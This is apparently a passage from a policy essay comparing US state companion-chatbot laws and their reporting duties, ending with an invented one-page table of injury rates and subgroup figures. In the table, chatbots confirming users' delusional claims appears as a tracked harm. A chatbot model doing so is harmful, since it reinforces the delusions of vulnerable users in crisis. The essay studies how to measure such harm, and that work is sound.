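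According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The reporting duties in California and Oregon are much narrower than the metrics described above, and neither state requires a rate, a subgroup figure or a tail figure.

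California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies. The office will post data from the reports online. The report may include "only the information listed", so a company that wanted to break down its referrals by age would have to do so elsewhere. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but doesn't require them to publish their measurements.

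An earlier version of the bill would have revealed somewhat more. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version included regular independent audits and annual counts of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Those counts would have been flawed, since a chatbot that gently asks a despairing user about suicide may be doing the right thing. But they would have separated users' distress from the chatbot's behaviour, while a count of referrals mixes the two.

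A referral count is very hard to interpret. It rises if more people are in crisis, if the company gets better at noticing them, if the chatbot repeats the hotline number in every reply, or if the product gains users. A company that overlooked most crises would report a reassuringly low number. The count also doesn't show how many people received referrals. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, so readers couldn't calculate a rate from the report alone.

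Oregon's law has the same weakness. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post a public report by 31 December each year with the number of referrals and the details of their protocol. Chatbots may refer users they identify as under 25 to a youth helpline instead of the national one, so some operators will already have a count by age group, but they need to publish only the total. The law takes effect in 2027 and each report covers the previous calendar year, so the first meaningful figure may not appear until the end of 2028. Washington requires a similar annual report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

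California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed a second law, SB 1119. L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and that OpenAI publicly supported it. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must summarise "the results of any evaluation" of each kind of harm the law covers.

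This is the closest any of these laws comes to a subgroup figure. But "any evaluation" seems to let the company choose the measure, and the company must document the assessment but need not publish it. Independent auditors will check compliance, and the first audits of chatbots already on the market are due by 1 January 2029. Full audit reports submitted to the state's attorney general are confidential, and the public will see only a high-level summary, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies with revenue under 500 million dollars need not provide even the summary before 2032. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) says the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits from 2028. Its summary may reflect an earlier draft, because it also describes a yearly risk assessment that the official digest does not mention.

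Adam's Law could still make a harm rate for minors easier to calculate, because companies must determine users' ages by specified methods. They can avoid this by giving every user the protections meant for children, and would then have no reason to find out who the children are. The law will also distort the 99th percentile of children's recorded time, which is likely to fall near two hours because their daily use will stop there unless a parent changes the setting. A child who moves to another app when the time runs out will look like a light user of both.

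Virginia has considered more detailed reporting but has not enacted it. In 2026 its legislature sent two bills to the commission for study. HB 635 would have made companies publish quarterly figures, such as how often they directed users to mental health services, along with an anonymised catalogue of incidents and safety test results. SB 796 would have required companies with at least 500,000 monthly users to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to the chatbot. These incident reports, like reports of drug side effects, would not provide a rate of harm.

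In August 2026 the commission recommended reintroducing legislation, including reports on crisis referrals, the conditions in which they occurred, and inappropriate replies to people in crisis. It also suggested collecting data on crises linked to digital harms from Virginia's community mental health services. This may be its most useful proposal, because the data would come from clinics and include people the company never flagged. None of the commission's options includes a figure for a subgroup or for the worst-affected users, although its first principle is to reduce extreme harms for all users.

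Laws limited to companion apps would miss most emotional use. The commission cites a British government survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it might well include ChatGPT, but the commission notes concerns that the exemptions could exclude mainstream providers.

In Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of chatbots' risks and benefits for minors' mental health, and would block states from passing laws on the same matters. No federal chatbot bill had become law by August 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, to regulators. Like the Virginia proposal, this produces a list of cases, not a rate of incidents among minors or users in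 crisis.

### A model reporting table

A better report could fit on one page. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a company follows the ten million users its chatbot has on 1 January for a year. On that day, it groups them by verified age and by their answers to a short questionnaire about earlier psychosis and recent suicidal thoughts. "Injury" means a death or hospital admission after self-harm, or an admission for psychosis, whatever the cause. A university counts the injuries by aggregate linkage, so the company never sees anyone's medical records. Injury rates are per 100,000 users per year.

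| Measure | Number of users | Last year | This year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate, all users | 10,000,000 | 65 | 60 | 58 to 62 |
| Injury rate, minors | 1,000,000 | 99 | 100 | 94 to 106 |
| Injury rate, users at risk at the start | 200,000 | 800 | 800 | 761 to 839 |
| Injury rate, minors at risk at the start | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 to 1,139 |
| Injury rate, adults not at risk at the start | 8,820,000 | 45 | 41 | 39 to 42 |
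| Share of injuries among adults not at risk at the start | – | 61% | 60% | 59% to 61% |
| Replies confirming a delusional claim, mean of the worst 0.1% of users | 10,000 | 38 | 40 | 31 to 46 |
| Users who received 20 or more such replies | 10,000,000 | 5,600 | 6,000 | 4,700 to 7,100 |
| Effect of a new safeguard on the injury rate, users at risk | 200,000, split at random | – | −160 | −238 to −82 |
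| Effect of the safeguard on the share who contacted a person or crisis line | 1,260 surveyed | – | +5 points | +1 to +9 |

If it reported only the first row, the company could announce that its injury rate had fallen by 8%. The next rows show that the rates for minors and for users at risk didn't improve. The fall came from adults who were not at risk, and the most likely explanation is new low-risk users, since the chatbot grew from eight million users to ten million during the year.

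The 200,000 high-risk users are 2% of the total but have 27% of the injuries, so their risk is much higher than average. However, 60% of the injuries happen to adults whom the questionnaire rated as having no special risk. A regulator reading this table would want both safeguards for the high-risk group and a safer model for everyone.

For delusion-related replies, the figure for the 0.1% of users who received the most is more informative than the average, which would be a small fraction of one reply per user. The company also reports how many people received 20 or more, because new users don't lower that count. Most of the uncertainty in these two rows comes from labelling errors. If the company used the same version of its classifier in both years, the change between them might be more reliable than either figure, but an increase from 5,600 to 6,000 is still too small to support much of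 a conclusion.

The injury rates include people who would have been injured without the chatbot, so they can't show how many injuries it caused. The last two rows come closer because the company gave the new safeguard to a random half of the users at risk. That half had 720 injuries per 100,000 people, compared with 880 in the other half. The company also asked some people in each half whether they had contacted someone for help, because a safeguard that prevented injuries by driving people away from a useful chatbot might deprive them of other benefits. The trial shows that the safeguard helped, but not what would have happened to these users without a chatbot.

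A small company could not fill in this table by itself. With 100,000 users and the same rates, it would have about 200 minors at risk and expect two injuries among them in a year, so the interval for their injury rate would run from about 120 to 3,600 per 100,000. Several small companies could pool their figures if they used the same questionnaire and the same definition of injury, which a regulator could require.
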